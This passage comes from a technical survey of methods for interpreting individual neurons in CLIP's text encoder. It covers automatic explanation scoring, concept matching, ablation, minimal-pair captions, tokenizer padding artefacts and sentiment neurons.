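A random sample of 1,000 new test captions would include only about five on which the neuron is active at the original threshold. It is more efficient to draw two separate samples. One has 200 new captions that contain "!", and the neuron should be active on about 45 of them. The other has 200 new captions on which the neuron is active, and about 180 of them should contain "!".

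### Explain-and-simulate scoring

Interpreting and testing 24,576 neurons by hand is impractical. In 2023, Bills and colleagues automated the process for neurons in a language model. One language model receives text excerpts with the neuron's activations and writes an explanation of what activates it. A second model receives only the explanation and new text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a similar pair of models to study neurons in a generative model that takes both images and text.

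The score depends heavily on the text in the test. For the invented neuron, let the simulator output 1 for every caption that fits the description and 0 for the rest, and count the neuron's activation as 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. One test set is a random sample from the corpus. The other mixes equal numbers of captions on which the neuron is active and inactive. The correlations are:

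| Description | Random captions | Half active, half inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Exclamation marks | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Greetings with an exclamation mark | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Testing on the balanced set can't distinguish the two descriptions because the set has very few counterexamples to the first one, which are captions with "!" on which the neuron is inactive. A random sample avoids this problem but has to be large, since the neuron is active on only 0.5% of captions.

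Explain-and-simulate scoring already works on text, so it needs less adjustment than methods made for images. The text should appear as CLIP's tokenizer produces it, in lower case and with a visible end-of-text marker. When the simulator predicts the activation at a word, its input should include only the text up to and including that word, because the neuron's activation there doesn't depend on later text.

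The wording of the explainer's instructions also matters. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) prints its full prompt for describing SAE features of text. The prompt tells the explainer to consider capitals and punctuation where they seem relevant, warns that a unit may respond to only part of a word, and distinguishes token-level units from concept-level ones, which are active on most words of a suitable sentence. For CLIP, only the advice about capitals would be useless. The description of concept-level units would need to change, because a CLIP neuron cannot respond to a caption's mood before the words that reveal it.

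Automatic descriptions can be too vague to test. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and neurons, has the label "sentences with punctuation marks and emotional expressions" for one feature of Pythia-70M, a small text-only language model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the label, which could mean that the feature responds to text with both properties, to text with either one, or just to emotional text, which tends to contain exclamation marks. Each reading predicts different activations for "I am so sad" and "Opening hours: 9-5!".

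A filter can also remove punctuation neurons before anyone describes them. In a study of neurons that help a language model caption images, Schwettmann (2023) counted a neuron as interpretable if at least seven of its ten top tokens were English dictionary words of three or more letters. This excluded neurons that mainly produced word fragments or punctuation from the analysis of objects in images, which is reasonable for that purpose. But a survey of CLIP's text encoder that used the same filter would report no punctuation neurons, even if there were many.

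### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) does without a language model and chooses each neuron's label from a fixed list of concepts. It was designed for networks that process images, and it works in three steps. First, it uses CLIP to compute a vector $I_i$ for each of $N$ test images and a vector $T_j$ for each concept, and stores their similarities in a table:

$$P_{i,j} = I_i\cdot T_j$$

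Second, it records the neuron's average activation on each image, which gives a list $q$ of $N$ numbers. Third, it compares $q$ with each column of the table and picks the concept whose column is most similar. If a neuron is active on the same images that CLIP scores as close to "dog", its label is "dog".

According to its abstract, *CLIP-Dissect* is 10 to 200 times more efficient than earlier methods and more accurate on final-layer neurons. Researchers can measure accuracy on those neurons because each unit in an image classifier's last layer stands for a known class. CLIP's text-side neurons have no known correct labels, so nobody could check the method on them in the same way.

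To use the method on text, one would replace the images with captions, and $P_{i,j}$ would become the similarity between caption $i$ and concept $j$. This can fail if CLIP's text encoder also supplies the similarities. For example, if the encoder removes most information about punctuation before the final vector, the column for "exclamation marks" will be almost unrelated to which captions contain one. The method then can't label an exclamation-mark neuron in an earlier layer, even if the neuron is perfectly reliable. For punctuation, one can avoid this by filling the column with 1 for captions that contain "!" and 0 for the others. For mood, the column could come from human ratings or a separate text model.

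### Following a neuron's effect to the output

These methods start from what makes a neuron active. Gandelsman and colleagues instead traced what the neurons in CLIP's image encoder contribute to the final vector. They considered only one kind of route, from the neuron through a later attention step to the output, and called the total along these routes the neuron's second-order effect. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$ and image $I$, it is

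$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\big(a_{n,i}\,\alpha_{i}^{l',h}\big)\big(P\,W^{l',h}\,v_n\big)$$

Here $a_{n,i}$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$ in the image, and $\alpha_i^{l',h}$ is the weight with which attention head $h$ in layer $l'$ passes information from that position to the output position. The matrix $W^{l',h}$ is the transformation that the head applies to this information, $v_n$ is the vector that the neuron adds, and $P$ is the projection into the shared embedding space. The first bracket depends on the image, while the second depends only on the model's weights.

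The team tested how much these effects matter in ViT-B/32 by replacing them with their averages over about 5,000 images and measuring accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test. Layers 8 to 10 mattered most. Replacing a neuron's effect with its average on most images reduced accuracy only slightly, but doing so on just the 100 images where the effect was largest reduced it significantly. They conclude that a single neuron's effect is significant for less than 2% of images.

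The formula adds up contributions from many heads, but one fixed direction per neuron approximates the result well. The team wrote this direction as a weighted sum of a few caption vectors, which serve as the neuron's description. For one neuron in layer 9, the description drawn from a pool of 30,000 common words included "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent".

A version for the text encoder would replace the images with captions and the output position with the end-of-text token. It would find no effect for last-layer neurons, because no attention step follows them, so their effects would have to be calculated directly. The pool of descriptions would be a more serious problem. Single words cannot describe a response to punctuation, so the pool would have to include captions that differ only in punctuation, and these might have nearly identical vectors. The 2% figure applies to images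 and image neurons, and nobody knows the equivalent for captions. If effects in the text encoder are equally rare, a random sample of 200 captions would contain at most about four that matter for a given neuron.

### Subtracting a baseline

A neuron can activate strongly for a word without responding to that word in particular. In a 2021 project on CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder, students searched for the unit most responsive to a picture of the word "Trump" and found one that responds to lettering in general. They then rendered the meaningless string "eeeeee" in the same way and subtracted its activations from those for "Trump". The units with the largest differences were meaningful.

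The same subtraction works for captions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one text-side neuron has an activation of 5.0 for "a photo of a dog!" and 4.8 for "a photo of a dog.", while another has 1.5 and 0.1. The first neuron has the higher activation for the caption with the exclamation mark, but the second has the larger difference, 1.4 compared with 0.2. The choice of baseline determines what the subtraction removes. A string like "eeeeee" would be a poor baseline for the text encoder. The image encoder receives it as a picture of lettering, but the tokenizer would turn it into one or more unusual tokens, and the neuron may respond to those tokens for unrelated reasons. An ordinary caption that lacks only the property being tested is safer.

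### Searching for text instead of collecting it

A corpus contains only what people have written, so the text that would activate a neuron most may not be in it. For images, feature visualization avoids this problem by adjusting the input in small steps. Text cannot be adjusted this way because no token lies halfway between "dog" and "!". Trying every sequence is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens gives about $3\times10^{23}$ sequences of five tokens.

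Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried several ways around this on their own copy of Imaginet. They first adjusted the word vectors directly, as one would adjust pixels. The resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, so they did not correspond to any readable text. A better method assigns each position a probability for every word in the vocabulary and adjusts the probabilities. With $x_t$ the adjustable scores at position $t$, these are

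$$p_t=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log \mathrm{softmax}(x_t)+g_t}{\tau}\right)$$

where softmax turns scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, $g_t$ is random noise, and $\tau$ is a setting that the program slowly lowers. At first each position holds a mixture of many words. As $\tau$ falls, nearly all of the probability moves to one word, and the result is real text.

Optimized phrases produced higher activations than phrases found by searching the caption corpus. For one unit in the visual pathway (a coordinate of the predicted image vector, not a hidden unit), the best five-word phrase in the corpus was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.4. The optimized phrase consisted of "fangs", "calzone", "raspberries", "sandwhich" and "pizzas", and had an activation of 64.5. Optimized phrases for the visual pathway rarely contained words like "a" and "and", so the pathway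 seems to ignore them. A corpus search would suggest that these words matter, because people don't write captions without them.

The search also revealed a second meaning for the unit that predicts the word "race" in the language pathway. The corpus suggested that this unit responds to horse racing, but its optimized phrase mentioned both horses and motorcycles. Poerner and colleagues had expected the search to have this advantage, since captions that combine unrelated topics are rare.

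For CLIP's text encoder, such a search could start from the activation of a hidden neuron, whereas Goh and colleagues used hill climbing to find text that matched an image neuron. A string like the one about fangs and calzone is unlike anything in the training data, so a strong response to it may be weak evidence of how the neuron behaves on real captions. The optimized text is probably most useful for generating new hypotheses to test on ordinary captions.

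### Minimal pairs

In real captions, exclamation marks come with greetings, short sentences and advertisements, and a corpus search can't fully separate these. A minimal pair is two captions that differ in one respect only. To decide between the two descriptions of the invented neuron, four captions are enough to show the idea:

| Invented activation at the last mark | With "!" | With "." |
|---|---|---|
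| "happy birthday" | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| "two dogs run" | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The exclamation mark adds 2.6 after the greeting and 0.1 after the other caption. The neuron therefore responds to the combination of greeting and exclamation mark, and neither label alone describes it. A real test would use hundreds of such sets with different wording, since any single caption may be unusual in some way.

Replacing a mark is better than deleting it, because deletion moves the end-of-text token one position earlier, which may change the activation by itself. It also helps if the two captions differ as late as possible, since all activations before the difference are then identical.

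*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* applied a similar idea to CLIP's image encoder, using artificial images that varied a few properties such as colour and location. It divided a neuron's response to each value of a property by the total across values, then computed the entropy of these shares. Low entropy means that one value accounts for most of the response. For text, suppose a neuron's average response is 3 to "!", 0.5 to "?", 0.3 to "." and 0.2 to ",". The shares are 75%, 12.5%, 7.5% and 5%, and the entropy is 1.18 bits, compared with 2 bits for equal responses. The entropy doesn't depend on the overall size of the responses, so a neuron with activations a hundred times smaller would look equally selective. The units in that study are outputs of the MLP's second linear layer, not hidden units.

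### Ablation

Minimal pairs show what activates a neuron, but not whether the neuron affects the caption's vector. To test that, a researcher can change the activation while the encoder processes a caption. The simplest ablation sets it to zero, but zero may be unusual for the neuron. If its activation is normally around 1.2, setting it to zero gives later layers an input that was rare in training, and the result may be due to that unusual input. Replacing the activation with its average avoids most of this problem.

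For the invented neuron, the natural measure is the cosine distance between the vectors of "happy birthday!" and "happy birthday.". If ablating the neuron reduces that distance from 0.10 to 0.04, the neuron accounts for a good part of the exclamation mark's effect. The researcher should also ablate other neurons of similar activation for comparison, because removing almost any active neuron changes the vector somewhat. Ablating the original neuron should hardly change the vectors of unrelated captions, and the researcher should check this too.

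*The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) did this kind of ablation on attention heads, rather than neurons, in contrastive text encoders. For a prompt containing a negation, the study set the output of each of the 96 heads to zero in turn and recomputed the similarity between image and text. It did this for CheXagent, a medical model, and for two fine-tuned versions. The same code could loop over neurons, but that would take much more computing time. A related technique, causal tracing, intervenes on activations at chosen layers and positions. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) used it to follow negation through CLIP's text encoder.

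A neuron may matter even if ablating it has little effect. Gandelsman and colleagues note that many neurons in CLIP's image encoder encode the same concept, so others can make up for a missing one. They compared two ablations of all the neurons in layer 9. Replacing only the second-order effects with averages left ImageNet accuracy at 29.6%. Replacing the activations, which lets later layers adjust, left it at 52.3%. The team attributes the smaller loss to "self-repair". The text encoder may behave the same way, in which case researchers would have to ablate groups of similar neurons. A small effect is therefore only weak evidence against a description, though a large, specific effect is good evidence for it.

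### Random directions and the BERT illusion

A neuron's top captions can look meaningful even if the neuron is not a meaningful unit, because captions with similar wording tend to produce similar activations throughout the encoder. If one birthday greeting has a high value on any weighted sum of neurons, other birthday greetings probably do too. To control for this, researchers choose random directions in the same layer. For each direction, they multiply the 2,048 activations by random weights, add up the results, and collect the captions with the highest sums. People who don't know which lists come from neurons then describe both kinds. If they find themes in the random lists as often as in the neurons' lists, an interpretable list is not evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

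A stricter test compares the neuron with learned directions in the text encoder's hidden states. For negation, *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that a linear classifier on these states can separate captions from their negated versions almost perfectly. A claim that one neuron encodes a concept would be more interesting if the neuron separated examples nearly as well as the best learned direction.

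*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) is the best-known warning about top examples. The team ran sentences from several datasets through BERT, a text-only model, and looked for the concept behind each neuron's strongest activations. The same neuron seemed to encode one clear concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. According to *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), the concepts from different datasets were entirely unrelated, and the team concluded that none of them reflected what the neuron encodes.

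Suppose, for example, that a neuron in CLIP's text encoder responds to short, emphatic phrases. Its top captions would be "sale!" and "50% off!" in a corpus of shop listings, but "happy birthday!" and "merry christmas!" in a corpus of family photographs. A reader would call it a shopping neuron after seeing the first corpus and a celebration neuron after seeing the second. Each description might pass a test on new captions from the same corpus, so the held-out captions should include some from a different source. The illusion was found in BERT, which is trained on a different task and, unlike CLIP's text encoder, lets tokens attend to later ones. Its frequency in CLIP's text encoder is unknown, but the argument about similar captions applies to any encoder, so the test is worthwhile.

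### Recent work on the reliability of descriptions

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) proposes addressing the problem of the silent exclamation marks by showing the model that writes the description contrasting examples as well as those that activate the neuron. In a test on 200 neurons in a CLIP image encoder, with three labels for each, the model produced 529 different labels out of 600 when it saw contrasting examples, compared with 390 when it saw only activating images. For one neuron, a label about women replaced a broad one about human activity. The new labels also matched the neurons' activations more closely for all but one of the labelling models, by over 18% in the best case.

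This seems promising for text, where the contrasting examples would be captions that contain "!" but don't activate the neuron. However, the 200 neurons were those with the highest average activation. A neuron like the invented one, which is active on 0.5% of captions, would probably have too low an average to be among them, so the result might not hold for it.

In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) question the more basic assumption that a high activation means a concept is present and matters to the output. They argue that, in the vision models they study, a rise in activation need not mean that the concept has appeared, and even a negative activation can support a model's prediction of a concept. They instead train a small network to place each unit in CLIP's shared embedding space, using both the input image and the model's predicted label. They take activations from the vectors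 that pass between layers, so their "neurons" differ from the hidden units of an MLP.

The point about negative activations matters less for CLIP's text-side neurons, whose activations cannot fall below about −0.16. The general objection still applies, because a neuron's effect depends on both its activation and the vector $v_n$ it adds, and this vector may move a caption away from images that fit the description. For example, a neuron that is active on sad captions could make their vectors less similar to those of sad pictures. Its top captions would look the same whether it increased or decreased this similarity, and only intervening on the activation or calculating with $v_n$ would reveal the difference.

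## Punctuation and the ends of sentences

Web captions contain full stops, commas, question marks and rows of exclamation marks, all of which CLIP's text encoder receives as tokens. No published study appears to report a text-side neuron that responds to these tokens. The available evidence comes from the tokenizer's code, from measurements of how punctuation changes CLIP's output, and from studies of the tokens that follow a prompt in image generators.

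### How the tokenizer handles marks

The tokenizer treats an unbroken run of symbols as one chunk. In OpenMMLab's copy of the code, "dog." and "dog ." produce the same tokens because the tokenizer drops the space, but "!!!" and "! ! !" produce different ones. Byte pair encoding may merge a common run such as "!!!" into a single token with its own vector, so a neuron that responds to one exclamation mark won't necessarily respond to three.

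Each basic symbol has two numbers in the vocabulary, one for the end of a chunk and one for any earlier position. According to the code, the "!" in "a dog!" is token 256, the full stop in "a dog." is 269, and the question mark in "a dog?" is 286. Token 0 is the "!" for earlier positions, and it appears only inside a longer run that byte pair encoding has not merged.

The tokenizer separates endings such as "'d" from their words, and it applies the same rule at the start of a word. If a caption puts the word dog between single quotation marks, the tokenizer splits it into "'d", "og" and a closing mark, so the network never receives the usual token for "dog". Tests of quotation marks can avoid this problem by using double ones.

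This tokenizer lower-cases text, but some related models keep capitals. OpenMMLab's file includes a wrapper for other tokenizers that does the same cleaning without the lower-casing. Other models receive no punctuation. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, has a "canonicalize" option that removes it, according to the documentation on Mintlify.

### Why a late mark is special

Each token in CLIP's text encoder can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The final punctuation mark is the last token before end-of-text and the only mark that comes after every word, so a neuron's activation there can depend on the whole sentence. For example, a neuron's activation at the "!" can depend on the word "dog" in "wow a dog!" but not in "wow! a dog".

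Comparing "a dog." with "a dog!" keeps the end-of-text token in the same position, while comparing either with "a dog" does not.

Very long captions can lose their endings. OpenMMLab's code cuts a caption to 77 tokens and puts the end-of-text token in the last place, so the final punctuation mark never reaches the network. The Python library Rofunc contains an adapted copy of CLIP's text encoder that instead picks a random window of 77 tokens. Only the last possible window includes the end-of-text token, and in any other the program reads the caption's vector at whichever token has the highest ID. A study of sentence endings should probably leave such captions out.

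### Boundary, genre or tone

If a neuron in CLIP's text encoder responds strongly to many captions with punctuation, it may be marking boundaries that the encoder uses to organise the caption. In "a black dog, a white cat", the comma could help later layers keep each colour with its own animal. The neuron may instead respond to the caption's genre, such as an advertisement, a headline, a question or a list. Punctuation is a clue to genre, and so is its absence, since headlines usually have no final full stop. The neuron might also respond to tone, such as the excitement that an exclamation mark suggests.

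The contrastive loss gives some reason to expect genre neurons. Advertisements tend to accompany product photographs, so recognising the genre should help the model match captions with images. A comma by itself has at most a weak association with what an image shows, so training would favour a boundary neuron only if it helped the encoder with the surrounding words.

Minimal pairs can distinguish between these explanations. The table shows the activation each predicts, using advertisements as the genre and excitement as the tone. For the boundary neuron, "high" means high activation at the punctuation mark.

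| Caption | Boundary | Advertisement | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog" | Low | Low | Low |
| "a dog." | High | Low | Low |
| "a dog!" | High | Perhaps raised | High |
| "a dog?" | High | Low | Low |
| "wow a dog" | Low | Low | High |
| "dogs for sale" | Low | High | Low |

The last two captions matter most because they suggest excitement or advertising without punctuation. If the neuron responds only to "a dog!" in the table, it is best described as a detector for the token "!". The researcher could then try "a dog!!!", which should activate a neuron for excitement at least as much as "a dog!" does, but may not activate a detector for the single mark.

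The token at which activation is measured also matters, because the end-of-text token is itself a boundary and a boundary neuron might be active there for all six captions. The neuron could also respond just after a punctuation mark, much as a neuron in the generative model LLaVA responds to the first word of sentences. The researcher should therefore record activations at every token up to end-of-text.

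Testing for neurons that encode questions or lists requires separate captions. A question neuron should respond to "is this a dog" as well as "a dog?". For lists, one could compare "dog, cat, bird" with "dog and cat and bird". A boundary neuron should respond to the commas in the first caption, while a list neuron should respond to both captions, as the food-list unit in the older caption network Imaginet seemed to do.

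A neuron that responds to every punctuation mark may not help organise the caption. To test whether it does, a researcher could ablate it at the full stop in "a black dog. a white cat" and in "a white dog. a black cat". If the encoder relies on the neuron to match each colour to its animal, ablation should move the two captions' vectors closer together. It should have less effect on a pair such as "a black dog." and "a white dog.", because each caption names only one animal.

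### False exclamation marks in the padding

An analysis can also find exclamation-mark neurons that don't exist, because the original code pads captions with zeros and token 0 is a form of "!". The pull request *Correrct Transformers Pad Token*, by patrickvonplaten, shows that OpenCLIP's tokenizer turns the caption "hello" into 49406, 3306, 49407 and then 74 zeros. Decoding these tokens would print 74 exclamation marks after "hello".

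The text encoder processes positions padded with zeros like any others. Its attention mask has no rule for padding, as Rofunc's copy shows, so every neuron has an activation at each of these positions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron has an activation of 2 at token 0 and 0 at all other tokens. A caption of 12 tokens is followed by 65 copies of token 0, so the neuron's mean activation over the 77 positions is 1.69. A caption of 40 tokens is followed by 37 copies, so the mean is 0.96. The researcher would conclude that the neuron responds more strongly to short captions. A program that printed the neuron's most activating token would print "!" for both captions, even if neither contained one.

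The padding tokens can also attend to the caption before them. If the neuron's activation at token 0 happened to be higher after birthday greetings, the researcher might understandably describe it as responding to excited exclamations, even though the activation came from padding. The neuron might not respond to a real "!", since the "!" at the end of a caption is token 256 and has a different vector. Training has probably done little to shape the vector of token 0, because padding cannot affect the caption's vector and the token is rare inside captions.

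Hugging Face's version of the tokenizer filled these positions with 49407, the end-of-text token. Patrickvonplaten opened the pull request to change this to match OpenCLIP. A LAION contributor agreed that the setting was wrong but later asked whether people were relying on it. With end-of-text padding, someone doing the same careless analysis would report neurons for the ends of captions.

At least one Hugging Face configuration uses "!" as the padding token and lists it as a special token with ID 0. The tokenizer may then also convert an exclamation mark in the caption to 0, so discarding every 0 would remove real punctuation. It is safer to print the token IDs for a few captions and keep only the positions up to the first end-of-text token.

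### What punctuation does to CLIP's output

*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* measured how small edits to a query change search results. Tran and Rossetto used seven CLIP-style models to rank about one million video frames for each of 190 queries written for video retrieval, then edited the queries and compared the rankings. Edits to punctuation and spelling changed the results less than paraphrases did, but even adding a full stop to the end of a query changed some results. A model fine-tuned to resist character-level changes and another with a large language model as its text encoder were the most stable under such edits.

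The study also defines a brittleness index, which compares the change in the ranking with the change in the query's vector:

$$\mathcal{B}=\log\left(\frac{\text{instability}\times D}{d}\right)$$

Instability is 0 when two rankings agree completely and rises as they diverge. The number $d$ is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the original and edited queries, and $D$ is the average distance between different queries. Tran and Rossetto find that, by this measure, CLIP overreacts most to trivial edits such as changes to punctuation and case.

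Part of that result may come from the index itself. If an edit turns a vector of length one through a small angle $\theta$, the cosine distance $d$ is about $\theta^2/2$, but similarities to images can change in proportion to $\theta$. Halving the angle then divides $d$ by four but may only halve the instability, which would double the fraction in the index. A very small edit can therefore score as more brittle than a large one even when the encoder does nothing unusual with punctuation. The index is also undefined for changes of case in most of the models, because they convert queries to lower case, which makes both $d$ and the instability zero.

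The ranking can also change without a punctuation neuron being involved. Among a million video frames, many are almost equally similar to a query, so a slight shift of the query's vector in almost any direction will reorder some of them.

Zero-shot classification may hide an effect that a search reveals. Suppose a full stop adds the same vector $s$ to every caption (ignoring the rescaling to length one). For an image $x$ and two class captions $y_1$ and $y_2$,

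$$x\cdot(y_1+s)-x\cdot(y_2+s)=x\cdot(y_1-y_2)$$

In classification, the full stop cancels out, so the model chooses the same class with or without it. In a search that compares two images with one caption, the full stop changes the difference in similarity by $(x_1-x_2)\cdot s$, which can reverse the order of the images. A neuron that responded identically to every final full stop could therefore affect searches while leaving classification accuracy almost unchanged.

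The best-known accuracy figures don't isolate the effect of the full stop. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (2023) reports that CLIP ViT-B/16 classifies 64.18% of ImageNet pictures correctly in the basic setting and 66.92% with the prompt "A photo of {}.", where the class name replaces the braces. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports a 1.3% improvement from its own standard prompt. Both prompts add words as well as a full stop, and the words could account for the whole gain. Testing each prompt with and without its full stop would be easy.

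Some researchers add the full stop on purpose. In *MADPromptS*, Caldeira, Boutros and Damer (2025) used CLIP's large model, ViT-L, to detect face morphs, images that blend two people so that a face-recognition system accepts either of them. They added a full stop to two prompts from earlier work, giving "face image morphing attack." and "bona-fide presentation.", because they said this matches CLIP's training.

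Caldeira and colleagues also note that earlier studies sometimes prepared images in ways that did not suit CLIP, so a comparison with those studies would not isolate the effect of the full stop either. Because a shift shared by both prompts' vectors cancels out, as explained above, the full stop would change CLIP's choices on this task only if it shifted the two vectors differently, perhaps by interacting with the words before it.

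The order of sentences in longer captions affects how accurately models match them to images. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) swapped the first two sentences of captions from DOCCI, a collection of detailed image descriptions that tend to open with a summary. The swap made OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 less accurate at matching images to captions, with the largest drop, 8.5%, for SigLIP 2. It did not change the words or full stops within each sentence, so the cause is probably position rather than punctuation. Replacing the full stop between the sentences with a comma, while keeping their order, could test whether the boundary itself has an effect.

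### End-of-text and padding in image generators

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion often use CLIP's text encoder, and many of them use its output vectors at all 77 positions. What the encoder computes at a comma or in the padding can therefore affect the picture, even in the last layer, where it could not affect CLIP's own output.

In *Padding Tone*, Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025) tested what information the different positions carry. They encoded a prompt, replaced the vectors at some positions with vectors from a prompt made only of padding, and generated images from the mixture. They generated ten images for each of 500 prompts and used CLIP to score how well the images matched the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 2, which uses a frozen CLIP text encoder (not trained further with the image generator), replacing the padding made almost no difference. Images generated from the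 padding alone matched the prompt poorly.

The end-of-text token carried much more. When the team kept only that token's vector, the average score for Stable Diffusion 2 was 0.31, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt. For Stable Diffusion XL it was 0.30, compared with 0.34. This is expected, because CLIP takes the caption's vector from that token. But CLIP also computed the scores, so if its text encoder discards some aspect of punctuation or tone before the final vector, the scores would barely reflect the loss. The experiment also replaced whole output vectors, so it can't show which neurons produced them.

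Other generators do use their padding. In LDM and a model based on LLaMA, whose text encoders were trained for image generation, the padding contained recognisable information about the prompt. In FLUX, the padding was nearly empty after text encoding but acquired information while the model generated the image. For a prompt about a cozy living room with a raccoon, the padding alone produced a cozy-looking scene that did not otherwise match the prompt well. This result does not show that CLIP has a neuron for coziness, because FLUX has a second text encoder, T5, and the information entered the padding during image generation.

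Padding tokens differ between generators, and sometimes within one. According to a forum post, *Cross Attention Probabilities in SD 1.4 of start of sentence token*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills unused positions with end-of-text tokens. Clement, in *different pad tokens across tokenizers results in errors*, notes that Stable Diffusion XL's two tokenizers use different padding tokens. The same prompt can therefore produce different artefacts in that model's two text encoders.

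### Comparison with language models

Research on language models suggests another possible explanation for a neuron that responds to punctuation. Toker and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2020 that found that attention in models such as BERT often goes to full stops, separators or the first token. Researchers called this "no-op" attention. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so even when no token is useful, the weight has to go somewhere, and placing it on a token with little content affects the output least. Later work has trained language models to use filler tokens, including rows of dots, for additional computation.

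Attention weights in CLIP's text encoder also add up to one, so a neuron at a full stop might help the full stop absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere. But every caption already begins with the same start marker, which every position can attend to, so the full stop would be needed less for this than in a model without one. A researcher could test the idea by ablating the neuron at the full stop and checking whether attention from the end-of-text token moves to the start marker while the caption's vector stays nearly the same.

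## Emotional language and mood

If a neuron's top captions are full of sad people, complaints and rainy streets, the label "sadness neuron" is ambiguous. The neuron may respond to emotion words such as "sad", to the writer's tone, as in "ugh, finally", to the mood of a scene, as in "a gloomy street", or to valence, psychologists' term for how pleasant or unpleasant something is. No published study appears to have tested single neurons in a contrastive text encoder for any of these. The nearest evidence comes from text-only models, CLIP's image encoder and the vectors that CLIP's text encoder produces.

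### Captions that tell the four apart

Most emotional captions combine several of these properties, so a test needs captions that have some of them but not others. The table shows how four hypothetical neurons should respond, with annoyance as the tone, gloom as the mood and unpleasantness as the valence. The first neuron responds to any emotion word, whether happy or sad.

| Caption | Emotion words | Annoyed tone | Gloomy scene | Unpleasantness |
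|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a sad man" | High | Low | Perhaps raised | High |
| "ugh, finally" | Low | High | Low | Unclear |
| "a gloomy street" | Low | Low | High | High |
| "a rotten apple" | Low | Low | Low | High |
| "a smiling man at a funeral" | Low | Low | High | Unclear |
| "not happy" | High | Perhaps raised | Low | High |
| "the word sad on a mug" | High | Low | Low | Perhaps raised |

The token at which activations are measured also matters. Activations for "a smiling man at a funeral" and "a smiling man at a wedding" can differ only from the last word onwards, so researchers should compare them there and at the end-of-text token. A neuron for unpleasantness could already be active at "happy" in "not happy", but not in "happy? not at all", where the negation comes later.

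The contrastive loss probably rewards these properties unequally. Emotion words often accompany pictures of faces, and a gloomy street looks different from a sunny one. *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision-Language Representations of Built Environments* (2026) relies on this kind of visual information to predict, from the vectors of CLIP's image encoder, how people rate built spaces for valence and for arousal (how calm or excited a feeling is). A writer's annoyance helps match a caption to an image only if annoyed people post recognisably different pictures, so neurons for tone seem the least likely of the four.

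### The sentiment neuron of 2017

The best-known emotional neuron in a text model predates CLIP. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read each review one byte (roughly one character) at a time and learned to predict the next byte. Its training included no labels marking reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

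The team then ran labelled reviews through the network, recorded the 4,096 values after the last character, and trained a linear classifier on them. A penalty pushed the classifier's weights towards zero unless they were useful. Inspecting the weights led the team to one unit whose values on IMDB film reviews formed two separate groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

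Radford and colleagues concluded that the sentiment unit holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment. The small gap between the classifier that uses only this unit and the one that uses all 4,096 shows that the other units add little, but they could contain the same information. Training a classifier without the sentiment unit would show how much of it they contain.

The team also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. Setting it to 1 produced mostly favourable reviews, and setting it to −1 produced mostly unfavourable ones. The unfavourable reviews sometimes contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) used the same intervention to control the sentiment of fake reviews. It describes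 a sentiment neuron as a unit whose values fall into two groups across several sentiment datasets, which is a sensible requirement because a neuron can look very different from one dataset to the next.

Why a single unit in the network came to represent sentiment is an open question. Radford and colleagues suggest that sentiment helps to predict the rest of a review, and that operations which act on each unit separately may favour representing a feature in a single unit. The second reason could also apply to CLIP's MLP neurons, but the first does not, because CLIP's text encoder isn't trained to predict text. The network also did poorly on SICK, which uses sentences drawn from descriptions of images and videos to test how closely two sentences are related in meaning. Its scores had a correlation of 0.792 with human ratings, compared with 0.858 for an older model trained on books.

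*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes sentiment in GPT-2 small, a text-only transformer, as a direction in the model's activations to which various neurons contribute. A few neurons add vectors much closer to this direction than the others do. One neuron seems to be active on words like "however" when they follow something negative, and another on negative words after a contraction with "not". The paper calls such examples anecdotal. The layers of CLIP's text encoder have much the same design. If the encoder represents sentiment similarly, a search for one sentiment neuron may instead find several neurons that each make a small correction.

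### Emotion neurons in CLIP's image encoder

Goh and colleagues surveyed CLIP's image encoder and found dozens of neurons that each respond to a different emotion. Most of them respond to several kinds of evidence. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to pictures of words like "joy". The surprise neuron responds to faces, even mostly hidden ones, and to written slang such as "OMG!". A "creative" neuron responds to art studios. Others are narrower, such as one that responds mainly to silly expressions, especially the pursed lips known as "duckface", and to peace signs.

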